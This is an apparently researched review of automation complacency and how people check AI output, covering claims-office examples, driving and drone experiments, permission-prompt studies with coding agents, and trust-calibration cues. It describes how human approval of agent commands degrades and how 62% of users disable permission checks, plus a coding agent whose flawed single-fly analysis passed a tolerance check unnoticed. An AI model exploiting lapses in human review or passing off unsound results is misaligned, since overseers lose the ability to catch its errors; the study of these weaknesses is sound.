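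It is reasonable for these operators to lower their estimate of the error rate if they began with a loosely held 1% and then saw 100 correct proposals. But the software is no better than before. Over the remaining 300 claims of the first shift, an operator who stops checking after 100 will save 300 minutes but, on average, let through three errors and lose 600 minutes to them.

Once the operator stops checking, wrong proposals look the same as right ones, so the operator has little reason to revise the belief. Some errors may be discovered in other ways, but a claimant who is paid too little is more likely to complain than one who is paid too much. The operator may even become more confident in the software. If the operator counts the next 400 unopened claims as correct, the estimated error rate falls to 1 in 600, even though the operator has learned nothing new about the software.

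A run of correct advice lowers a firmly held estimate of the error rate more slowly than a loosely held one. If the operator has seen an audit in which 10 of the last 1,000 proposals were wrong, the estimate is still 1%, but it now takes 1,000 correct proposals in a row to lower it to 0.5%. Only about one such operator in 3,000 would ever stop checking, even counting runs with some errors. In Chung and Yang's experiment, the starting beliefs of the Bayesian decision makers carried, on average, about as much weight as 180 trials, which is closer to the operator with a loosely held estimate than to the one who has seen the audit.

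The operator in this example also thinks only about the claim on the screen, but each check also shows whether later claims need checking. Someone planning for a whole year's work would therefore keep checking past the 100th correct proposal, and might still open a few files after concluding that most were not worth the minute.

### When less checking is the right decision

If the software's true error rate were 0.3%, checking all 400 claims would take 400 minutes and prevent an average of 1.2 errors, worth 240 minutes. An operator who skipped the checks would miss those errors but would still be making the right choice, because checking would take more time than it was worth.

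In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure is not evidence of complacency, because an operator with several things to watch must sometimes be looking elsewhere. To show complacency, researchers must first work out how often an ideal operator would look, then show that real operators look less often. Moray and Inagaki concluded that no existing study, including the 1993 flight simulation, had done this. Moray later called operators who check as often as they should "eutactic" and those who check too often "sceptical".

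*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to supply the missing standard for efficient monitoring in a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigned penalties to different ways of dividing attention and calculated which had the smallest penalty. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others. However, their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency from growing trust should have made it less efficient. They may have begun with a bad strategy and improved with practice.

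The calculation also showed that the best way to divide attention did not depend on the automation's reliability, but in the claims example, reliability determines whether checking is worth the time at all. The "optimal" amount of checking depends on the costs and the task that researchers assume in their model, so the same behaviour can be judged complacent or sensible depending on those assumptions.

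Chung and Yang's experiment gives some support to Moray and Inagaki. Participants had to keep a drifting circle centred on one screen, and could either switch to another screen to check the drone photographs or follow the detector without looking. The disbelievers checked on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. Despite the extra checking, they did not score significantly higher at detecting threats (402 points out of 500, compared with 387), and they scored much lower at keeping the circle centred (562 out of 1,000, compared with 695). They ended with fewer points overall, even though the detector they distrusted was wrong about a third of the time.

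But that result depends on the scoring. Chung and Yang set the points so that concentrating on either task would gain as much as it lost on the other. If missing a threat had lost participants 200 times as many points as a moment away from the tracking task, the disbelievers might have outscored the others.

Defenders of the idea of complacency have replied by measuring checking directly. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, gave 24 people an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. They recorded how much of the information needed for verification each person viewed before accepting a diagnosis. Participants generally viewed too little, and those who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Merritt and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies with similar results, in which people who missed the automation's errors had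 spent less time looking at the part of the screen that showed what it was doing.

These studies avoid inferring complacency from missed errors, but they only partly answer Moray and Inagaki. Looking at everything needed to verify a diagnosis is a standard for certainty, and reaching certainty may take more effort than it is worth. Merritt and colleagues point out that Parasuraman and Manzey accept in their review that favouring manual tasks may be rational when an automated aid is highly reliable.

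In the claims example, an operator who stops checking after 100 correct proposals is acting sensibly on a mistaken belief about the software's error rate. The amount of checking would be enough if that belief were correct, but it is too little for the true rate. An employer who wants to prevent losses should use the true rate, but if everyone in the office has stopped checking, there is no record from which to calculate it.

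Operators who know how reliable the software is may still check too little, because they do the checking while the employer usually bears the loss from a missed error. If a check takes one minute, and a missed error takes up 200 minutes of the employer's time but only ten of the operator's, checking saves the operator time only when more than one proposal in ten is wrong. Below that rate, an operator who knows the error rate exactly might still skip nearly every file. A message about the software's true reliability would not change this, but making the check quicker might.

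### Watching the road and still crashing

An operator who is looking at a hazard may still fail to act if they expect the machine to deal with it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a 2018 paper by Trent Victor of Volvo Cars and colleagues, demonstrated this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a car whose automation was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, a vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the driver had to act to avoid hitting.

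Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their responsibility to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had not understood the need to act, because they expected the car to handle the situation.

An eye tracker would have classed these drivers as attentive. Similarly, a log of opened files would make an operator in the claims office look diligent even if they had looked at evidence contradicting the proposal and still accepted it.

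Some drivers might have crashed because they were thinking about something else while looking at the road. The experiment cannot fully separate that from misplaced trust, because nobody can directly observe what a driver expected in the seconds before a collision. But the crashes are strong evidence against using gaze as the only measure of supervision. The crash rate is weak evidence of how often office workers would make the same mistake, because a driver has seconds to revise an expectation built up over half an hour, while a claims operator can take a minute to think about a payment that looks odd.

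### Why some people check less than others

Researchers have tried for decades to predict who will become complacent. The best-known questionnaire for this is the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993. They collected 100 statements about automation and kept 16, such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." People who agree with more of these statements score higher on "complacency potential".

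The scale is dated, with some items referring to video recorders and card catalogues. Singh and colleagues used answers from 139 people to sort the items into four groups: confidence, reliance, trust and safety. When Merritt and colleagues gave the 12 items they could obtain to 475 people, the answers fit neither those four groups nor a single overall scale. Items within each of the trust, reliance and safety groups were only weakly related to one another, with internal consistency scores of 0.34 to 0.39, whereas researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

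Evidence on whether the scale predicts missed errors is contradictory. In the 1993 study that Lee and See describe, people with high scores caught more of the automation's failures than those with low scores. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, summarises a study in which people with high complacency scores were worse at monitoring an automated system. The 40 undergraduates in that study managed fuel and did a tracking task by hand while monitoring the system, in two 40-minute sessions a day apart.

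They were also worse at the manual tracking task, where trust in automation should not have mattered. Their complacency scores correlated strongly with their questionnaire scores for everyday mental lapses (0.71) and proneness to boredom (0.60). The scale was meant to measure attitudes to automation, but in this group it may largely have identified people who have difficulty paying attention to anything, which could explain their poor tracking. An employer who used it to choose operators would not know whether a high score meant excessive trust or poor concentration.

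Merritt and colleagues' newer questions about monitoring accounted for about 14% of the variation in how often people said they would check automation, compared with 1% for the old scale. The higher figure is not surprising, because answering the newer questions is almost the same as saying how often you would check. Someone who agrees that constant monitoring "is a waste of time" will expect to do less of it. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the questions against actual behaviour, for example by tracking where people look.

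People's general trust in machines also has limited value for predicting how they will respond to a particular system. In Yang and colleagues' memory experiment, people who were initially more inclined to trust machines ended with higher trust in the algorithm, but the amount their trust rose or fell after each trial did not differ significantly from other participants'. A 2026 report from USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that people with more trust in automation generally also had more trust in the particular system they were using, but neither kind of trust predicted how much they used it. Participants were more likely to hand over changeable tasks such as tracking and managing resources, and more likely to comply with the automation when their mental workload was high.

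Chung and Yang looked for personality differences between their three groups. Seven of the 28 characteristics they measured differed significantly, when chance alone would produce one or two. Disbelievers tended to be more anxious and to expect less from automation, while oscillators were more outgoing and cheerful. When they used the seven characteristics to predict which group a person belonged to, they were right 70% of the time. But 70% of the participants were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that everyone belonged to that group would have been about as accurate. The prediction's main advantage was identifying some disbelievers and oscillators, whom that guess would always miss.

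Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency among both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The checking example suggests one reason. If practice consists mostly of accepting correct proposals, it gives the operator more of the evidence that led them to stop checking.

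## How much checking declines when people review AI output

Most of the experiments described so far had volunteers operate simulated aircraft or process plants, or take memory tests. Researchers can now study the same behaviour in office work by looking at how people use coding agents, which are AI systems that build software by editing files and running commands on a computer. Many ask the user's permission before running a command. A user may approve hundreds of harmless commands before seeing one that would delete a database.

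### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on people using Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

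Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. When given the same commands, auto mode, an automated check that can replace routine approvals, blocked 937 of them (89%). Its rate did not change with session length, which is some evidence that the later commands were no harder to recognise as dangerous.

The decline accounts for few of the misses, because most testers approved the command even early on. If the early block rate of 17% had held throughout, about 179 of the 1,053 testers would have blocked the command instead of 143, avoiding only about 36 of the 910 misses.

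### Who had answered 50 prompts?

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Testers who approve prompts quickly reach the fiftieth much sooner than those who read every prompt, so if the researchers placed the dangerous command after a set amount of time, the late group would contain more of the hasty testers. Anthropic does not report how the researchers chose the command's position or how many testers were in each group.

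Suppose, for illustration, that careful testers have a 25% chance of blocking the command, hasty testers have a 1% chance, and nobody's behaviour changes during the session. If two-thirds of the early group are careful, that group will block 17% of the commands. If only one-sixth of the late group are careful, it will block 5%. These figures would match the experiment even though no tester had become less careful.

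Chance is a less likely explanation. Even if the late group had only 100 testers, five of whom blocked the command, chance would produce a gap that large between them and everyone else in only about one in a hundred such experiments. The findings on fading attention and runs of correct advice are also good reason to expect some decline within each person. But we can't tell from the experiment how much of the 12-point drop comes from people changing and how much from comparing different people.

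We also can't tell what kind of change took place, because Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused safe commands. Suppose early testers refused 3% of them. If late testers also refused 3%, their sensitivity (d′) would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2. If late testers refused only 0.5%, d′ would be unchanged, and by the formulas the whole decline would come from a stricter criterion for refusing.

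### What the testers stood to lose

The testers did not own the code, and losing the test environment would have done them little harm. Developers say they take such things into account when granting permissions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

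Experiments on other tasks also suggest that responsibility and rewards affect checking. Le and Kunz's *When humans stop thinking* concludes from six experiments that employees neglect to validate AI output mainly because nobody holds them accountable for monitoring it. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment with 450 people, half of whom received a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback on their answers. That half rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Because the same people received both the bonus and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

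The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for developers protecting their own systems, although the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or refused every action individually blocked about 60% of those seven.

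In Yan's experiment, 39% of the actions were bad, whereas the testers faced only one dangerous command in a whole session. The difference in results fits the low-prevalence effect found in visual search. But Yan's participants also had only 18 decisions to make, and their prompts described each action in ordinary language, so any of these differences might have helped them.

Anthropic published its figures while announcing that auto mode would become the default for many customers. Evidence that people review commands poorly strengthens the case for that change, and the company chose the testers, the environment and the commands. The counts are detailed enough to take seriously, but someone with no stake in the product should repeat the experiment.

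### An experiment that could measure the decline

A better experiment would give every tester the same number of prompts, perhaps 120, and place the dangerous command at random at prompt 5, 40, 80 or 120. This would spread careful and hasty testers evenly across the four positions. Each dangerous command should appear equally often at each position. Researchers would also have to prevent dropouts, or at least count them, because testers who reach prompt 120 may differ from those who give up.

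Adding a few strange-looking but safe commands would show whether late testers had become more reluctant to object or worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Recording how long each prompt stayed open would help identify people who had stopped reading. With about 140 testers at each position, the experiment would have a 90% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5% between any two positions, and a pool of 1,053 testers would be more than enough.

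This design would measure the average decline but not each tester's, since each tester would still see only one dangerous command. Researchers could measure individual decline by having testers return on several days and placing one dangerous command at a different position each day. Anyone who noticed the first would probably be more suspicious the next day, so researchers would need to vary the order of positions between testers and compare later results with the first day's.

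Researchers would need another comparison to distinguish fading attention from growing trust. Shortly before the dangerous command, they could tell half the testers that a different agent had taken over and give the other half a neutral message of the same length. Both messages would interrupt the routine, but only the first should undo trust built on the old agent's record. Repeating the experiment with developers working on their own code, again changing only the displayed text, would show how much the results depend on having a personal stake in the code.

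### Single commands and whole plans

Anthropic also reports that, outside the experiment, Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

The company suggests that many users approve requests by reflex, though it accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. The 97% approval rate, like any agreement rate, doesn't measure whether users refuse the right commands. If one command in a thousand deserved refusal, users who rejected 3% would refuse 30 times as many as necessary and might still approve the dangerous one.

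The figure for plans shows that Claude Code's users often object to what the agent proposes, but they may reject a safe, workable plan simply because they want a different approach. A plan also commits the user to more work than a single command does, so a minute spent reading it may save more time. And since one plan can lead to many commands, users have fewer plans than commands to read and less opportunity to approve plans out of habit.

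Plans also give users more information than raw commands do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes abstract plans and previews of file changes as the most informative approval prompts. A raw command on a single line, the form most commercial products use, is the least informative. Users might therefore reject few commands because they cannot tell what the commands would do, in which case paying more attention would not help.

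The 3% figure also excludes commands that users have exempted from review. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands in Bash, a program that runs typed instructions. If the least careful users see few prompts, more careful users are overrepresented in the 3% figure. These settings also remove routine requests, so the commands that still need approval may be riskier than average. Both effects would raise the rejection rate, so users might reject fewer than 3% of requests if every command needed approval.

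Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code. The rise to 97% might mean that users had become less careful, but better agents or different settings could also have caused it.

### Reliance from the first decision onwards

The testers' low blocking rate early in a session suggests that some people rely heavily on AI before they have much experience with a particular system. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five with an adviser (usually a language model), and could then change their answers. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation.

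Across the experiments, people with this feedback relied on consistently accurate models 67% of the time and on consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the wrong models persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate ones 38%. Reliance tended to be high in the first conversations and to fall only when people saw evidence of errors. It did not grow gradually as a model proved helpful. Trust may still grow with experience, as Yang and colleagues found, but reliance may have little room to rise if people already accept most of the advice.

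Jones and colleagues chose hard questions with two possible answers. When 90 other students tried the questions, only 47% of their answers were correct, so participants often had no good way to check the advice. A professional tester should find it easier to recognise a clearly dangerous command. Five conversations are also too few to show what happens after hours of work. The results help explain why over-reliance can be high at the start, but they are weak evidence against a later decline in checking.

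The decline in checking may depend on how a system helps. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises Spatola's own experiments. Systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time than systems that supported people's own deliberation. When the advice later became wrong, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors.

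This is closer to the claims operator's problem, because the errors came after people had become used to accepting help. But Spatola's summary gives the direction of the effects without sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers cannot tell from it whether the loss was large enough to matter in an office.

Some people may also become more careful even when checking declines on average. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, had participants use an AI tool to sort security alerts in a simulated operations centre. All were familiar with technical systems, but not all were professional security analysts. The alerts included harmless events, real attacks and deliberately misleading cases. Malamas and Koutras recorded each decision, how long it took and whether the participant overrode the tool.

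In Malamas and Koutras's experiment, some participants made faster decisions and overrode the tool less often as the session went on. Others remained sceptical after early errors and kept checking and overriding the tool even when its later recommendations were correct. The paper reports no sample size or numerical effects, so the experiment shows that both patterns can occur but not how common either is.

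They attribute the lasting scepticism to early errors, but all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so early errors alone cannot explain why only some became sceptical. Perhaps only some participants noticed the errors. Faster decisions might also reflect practice, and asking people to explain their reasoning during the task may have made them check more.

Some developers notice that they become less careful over months of ordinary use. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. The researchers suspect that the first figure is too low because it is self-reported. One interviewee blamed the number of prompts: "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." That person might keep approving requests without trusting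 the agent.

### Checking an agent after it has finished

Developers usually have other chances to catch an error besides the permission prompt. In the same survey, 73.9% of all 115 respondents said they manually reviewed the agent's changes, and 67.0% said they looked at its reasoning or activity logs. A developer who approves edits without reading them may plan to inspect them later. That is reasonable if the edits are easy to undo, but a later review can't prevent a command from permanently deleting files.

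Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes can also be demanding. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing coding agents on ordinary scientific tasks. The researchers set a task, let the agent run without watching it continuously, and then examined its results and the record of its actions.

One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The researchers discovered the mistake only when they reviewed the method.

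Reading the full record of an AI system's work is often impractical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages came to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. An operator with 72 seconds per case could not read a record of that length.

Experts can sometimes find a quicker check. The laboratory's lead researcher looked at a plot of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as it walks. If they did not, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But he described an error that might not show up in this plot. Some programming languages number the first video frame 0 and others number it 1, and an agent that overlooks the difference can attach every label to the wrong frame. The code still runs and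 the plot looks plausible. A permission prompt probably wouldn't reveal the problem either, because running the analysis is a harmless command.

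## Warnings triggered by signs of overtrust

An operator who has stopped checking an automated advisor sees few of its errors, and so has little reason to start checking again. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, propose breaking this cycle with an external prompt called a trust calibration cue.

The cue is part of a closed loop. Software records whether the operator relies on the advisor and displays a cue if this suggests overtrust. It then records the operator's next choices and stops displaying cues once those choices improve. An operator who relies on the advisor only when they should would never see a cue.

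### What choosing automation reveals

The software has to infer overtrust from behaviour, because asking operators to rate their trust every few minutes would interrupt their work. Okamura and Yamada start from three probabilities:

- P_auto is the advisor's reliability, meaning the probability that it does a task correctly.
- P_trust is the operator's estimate of P_auto, which is their trust in the advisor.
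- P_man is the probability that the operator would do the task correctly by hand.

Overtrust would mean that P_trust is greater than P_auto, but nobody can observe P_trust directly. If operators just want a correct result, they will choose automation over manual work only when they trust it more than themselves, that is, when P_trust is greater than P̂_man, their own estimate of P_man. Their choice therefore shows which of the two is larger, but not the value of either. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace this comparison to Lee and Moray, who showed in 1994 how trust and self-confidence relate to the use of automation.

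Okamura and Yamada therefore count an operator as overtrusting when two things are true:

P_trust > P̂_man and P_man > P_auto

Overtrust means the operator thinks the automation is better at the task when the operator is actually better. Undertrust is the reverse. The operator's choice between the two shows which one they think is better, but someone has to use knowledge of the task to determine which one actually is.

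This definition doesn't always agree with the ordinary meaning of overtrust. All three imaginary operators below choose automation.

| Operator | P_auto | P_trust | P_man | P̂_man | Trust too high? | Overtrust by the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts failing automation | 50% | 90% | 75% | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| Overrates good automation | 90% | 99% | 80% | 80% | Yes | No |
| Underrates their own skill | 50% | 50% | 75% | 40% | No | Yes |

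The second operator's mistake is harmless if the only choice is between automation and manual work, because automation is the better option anyway. But in the claims office, operators stop opening files because they trust very good software more than it deserves.

Choices are also poor evidence of trust when operators pick automation because it is quicker. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers nevertheless measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way. Okamura and Yamada's software detects only a poor choice, from which it infers overtrust.

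### From poor choices to a cue

The detection rule flags a task when the operator chooses automation even though manual work is more likely to succeed. A single poor choice may be a slip, so a cue appears only when the rule flags the current task and has flagged at least one of the previous two. In this invented trace, the automation becomes unreliable after the second task.

| Task | Better method | Operator's choice | Flag? | Flags in previous two tasks | Cue? |
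|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automation | Automation | No | – | No |
| 2 | Automation | Automation | No | 0 | No |
| 3 | Manual | Automation | Yes | 0 | No |
| 4 | Manual | Automation | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 5 | Manual | Manual | No | 2 | No |
| 6 | Manual | Automation | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| 7 | Manual | Manual | No | 1 | No |
| 8 | Manual | Manual | No | 1 | No |
| 9 | Manual | Automation | Yes | 0 | No |

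The operator gets no cue on task 9 because they did the previous two tasks by hand. Someone who used the worse method on every third task would therefore never see a cue.

### The drone experiment

Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online to fly a simulated drone along a road and look for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could let the drone inspect the road automatically or inspect a picture themselves. The instructions gave the average success rate of manual inspection as 75% and described automatic inspection as very reliable but dependent on the weather.

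The weather was good for the first six checkpoints, and automatic inspection was right 90% of the time. Then a thunderstorm began, the view darkened, and reliability fell to 50%. A meter on the screen showed the current reliability throughout.

One group received no cues. The other four received a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea." The cue came just after the participant pressed the button for automatic inspection. Participants never learned the correct answers, but those who chose automation saw the road picture alongside the drone's result.

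The analysis covers the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. Another 78, or 40% of the recruits, strayed too far from the route to finish in time. The storm figures below come from checkpoints 10 to 15.

| Cue | People | Manual choices, good weather | Manual choices, storm | d′, storm | Correct inspections, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
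| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |

During the storm, only the group with the written message differed significantly from the group without cues, both in manual choices and in d′. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the word "choice" directed people to what they could do differently, while the other cues only indicated that something was wrong. They also think thunder and drone noise may have masked the tone.

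Here d′ measures how well the person and the drone together distinguished potholes from intact road, whereas in earlier examples it measured how well people recognised wrong advice. It could rise without anyone becoming more discerning, because people with the written message handed fewer inspections to automation that was barely better than guessing.

Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups (p = 0.18), but the gap between 60% and 72% is close to what the extra manual work should have produced. Manual inspections during the storm were right about 88% of the time. At that rate, someone who did 63% of inspections by hand and left the rest to the drone would be right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for someone who did 22% by hand. The gain is probably real, but the experiment did not establish it, because six checkpoints per person are too few to measure accuracy well.

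### Why the reliability meter failed

People without cues chose automation 78% of the time in the storm, despite the thunder, the dark screen and a meter showing that reliability had dropped. Their small increase in manual inspection could easily have been chance (p = 0.28). In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, information about a system improved people's estimates of its reliability but likewise had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Okamura and Yamada cite evidence more favourable to permanent displays, from work by McGuirl and Sarter in which continually updated information about a system's confidence improved trust calibration.

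Some participants may have understood the meter but felt short of time. The goal was to inspect 22 checkpoints in 8.5 minutes. Okamura and Yamada expected an automatic inspection to take 10 seconds, a manual one 15, and the flight to the next checkpoint another 10. By those estimates, a participant could do at most 14 manual inspections and still finish on time, but 16 of the checkpoints were in the storm.

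Every group had the same time limit, so time pressure can't explain why the written message worked. But it may explain some of the reliance on automation among people who received no cues, which the detection rule would have treated as overtrust.

### Obeying a cue without revising a belief

In the drone experiment, the cue appeared only when manual inspection was the better choice, so participants could do well by switching methods whenever they saw it, without changing their opinion of the drone. Stopping the cues partway through the storm could show whether their opinion had changed, by revealing whether they kept inspecting by hand.

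Okamura's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, reports two further experiments that also leave this question open. In one, 70 people inspected 24 checkpoints, eight in each of three spells of weather. Some received the written message, which now appeared for undertrust as well as overtrust. The table shows how often people chose manual inspection.

| Order of weather | Cues? | First spell | Second spell | Third spell |
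|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, bad, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Bad, good, bad | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Bad, good, bad | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

When good weather came first, people with cues inspected far more checkpoints by hand during the bad weather than people without them. When bad weather came first, cues made no difference to manual inspection during that period. By the second period of bad weather, even people without cues were inspecting 63% of the checkpoints by hand. Okamura suggests that 16 tasks may have been enough for them to learn how the system behaved.

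So the cue was most useful when a good record had just become misleading, and within minutes experience had much of the same effect. A claims operator who doesn't open the files would not gain that experience, which is a reason to give them a cue. But the extra manual work in this experiment brought little measurable benefit. In the bad spell that followed good weather, d′ was 1.25 with cues and 1.12 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

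In the other experiment, 32 people supervised an autopilot steering a drone along a 10-kilometre course and could take over at any time. The software checked who was steering every 0.12 seconds and averaged the results over 12 seconds to decide whether the person was relying on the autopilot. People without cues steered by hand about two-thirds of the time in the first spell of good weather, even though the autopilot was more accurate. Many said afterwards that they took over when they thought the drone was about to leave the course.

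People with cues steered by hand 51% of the time in good weather, 74% in the storm and 48% after it. They strayed from the course by an average of 2.4 metres, compared with 3.5 metres for people without cues, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Warnings only against overtrust would not have helped the people who kept interfering with a good autopilot.

None of these experiments tested mistaken cues. The researchers controlled the weather, so they always knew which method was better on average. Okamura argues that trust in the monitoring software is not an issue because people don't know it exists, but they do see its messages. Over a long shift, an operator might begin to treat the absence of a cue as a sign that the advice was right.

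### Who is better at the task?

Outside the laboratory, someone has to estimate whether the operator's success rate (P_man) is higher than the automation's reliability (P_auto). Okamura and Yamada suggest estimating P_auto from the automation's design and P_man from trial runs. This may take a lot of data. For example, if an operator is right 90% of the time and the software 85%, an employer would need about 680 decisions from each, all with known answers, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

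An employer who knows that manual work is better could skip the cue and assign the task to a person. Okamura's framework leaves the choice with the operator because the operator is responsible for the outcome. That is a good reason to let a driver make the final decision, but an insurer can require operators to open certain files.

As it stands, the rule would do little in the claims office. Even the fairly careful operator in the first section was right 95% of the time, compared with 99% for the software. By this measure, manual work is never better, so no cue would appear however little the operator checked.

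To account for the consequences of checks and missed errors, Okamura proposes an extension that replaces each success rate with an expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With the times used earlier (one minute for a check and 200 minutes for a missed error), checking is worthwhile at a 1% error rate. But an operator who opened no files would now trigger almost 400 cues per shift, about 99% of them on sound proposals, and would probably soon ignore them.

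The cues are more useful if the employer knows which kinds of claims the software is more likely to get wrong. In the earlier example, three of the four errors were among 20 unusual claims. The average time lost by accepting a claim unread is 30 minutes for these unusual claims and about half a minute for ordinary ones. The rule would then produce cues only for the unusual claims.

The rule would have to use the last two unusual claims, skipping the ordinary ones in between, because unusual claims scattered through the queue would seldom fall within two places of each other. The cue would also have to appear before the acceptance becomes final, whereas participants in the drone experiment saw it after making their choice.

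### Predicting whether a cue will help

Okamura and Yamada's rule triggers a cue after poor choices, without predicting whether the cue will change the next choice. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, tried to predict each cue's effect before showing it.

Participants had to read distorted characters in 60 images. For each image, they either typed the characters themselves or gave the task to an AI, which was good at some styles of image and poor at others. The system could show them a cue, which was the AI's confidence in its answer for that image. A second model used the person's history of choices, cues and results to predict the probability that they would give the next image to the AI, with and without the cue. The system showed the cue if the predicted probability with it was sufficiently closer to the AI's chance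 of success than the probability without it.

For one participant, the model predicted a 35% chance of choosing the AI without the cue and 66% with it. The AI had an 85% chance of success, so the cue would reduce the gap between predicted reliance and the AI's chance of success from 50 percentage points to about 20. The system showed the cue, and the participant correctly chose the AI. One image earlier, the model had predicted a 96% chance of choosing the AI with or without the cue, so the system showed nothing. The participant, who had recently seen the AI fail three times in a row, typed the characters by hand, although the AI would have been right this time.

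Fukuchi and Yamada trained the model on choices by 151 people who had received cues at random, and it predicted up to 82% of choices correctly. They tested the system on 52 other people. With random cues, people became worse at choosing which images to give the AI as the number of cues fell, but reducing the number had little effect when the system selected the cues (p = 0.007 for the difference between the two patterns). However, the people with random cues came from the earlier data collection, so Fukuchi and Yamada did not randomly assign participants to the two methods.

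Matching reliance to the AI's success rate is also a questionable aim. If the AI succeeds on 70% of a certain kind of image and the person on only 60%, the person should give the AI all of them, not 70%. This probably mattered little in the experiment, because the AI's estimated chance of success was usually close to 0% or 100%. But Fukuchi and Yamada acknowledge that their method ignores human ability, which Okamura and Yamada's rule takes into account. Fukuchi and Yamada's method would also miss a claims operator who accepted everything from software with a uniform 99% success rate, because the operator's 100% reliance would nearly match that rate.

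A system could also time its cues by estimating the operator's trust. In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) used a cognitive model, a program that simulates human memory and decision-making, to represent people doing a visual search with an automated assistant. The model's estimate of the assistant's reliability mirrored people's own ratings. The model could also predict how disruptions, such as a change in the environment, would affect trust. Lebiere and colleagues consider using such predictions to adapt what the automation shows people.

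In principle, such a model could detect when an operator's estimate exceeds the software's audited reliability, before the overestimate leads to a poor choice. It might therefore help the operator who overrates good automation, whom Okamura and Yamada's definition leaves out. But Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) found in *Adjust for Trust* that records of people's interactions were not enough to identify accurately when trust was high or low.

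### Cues over longer sessions

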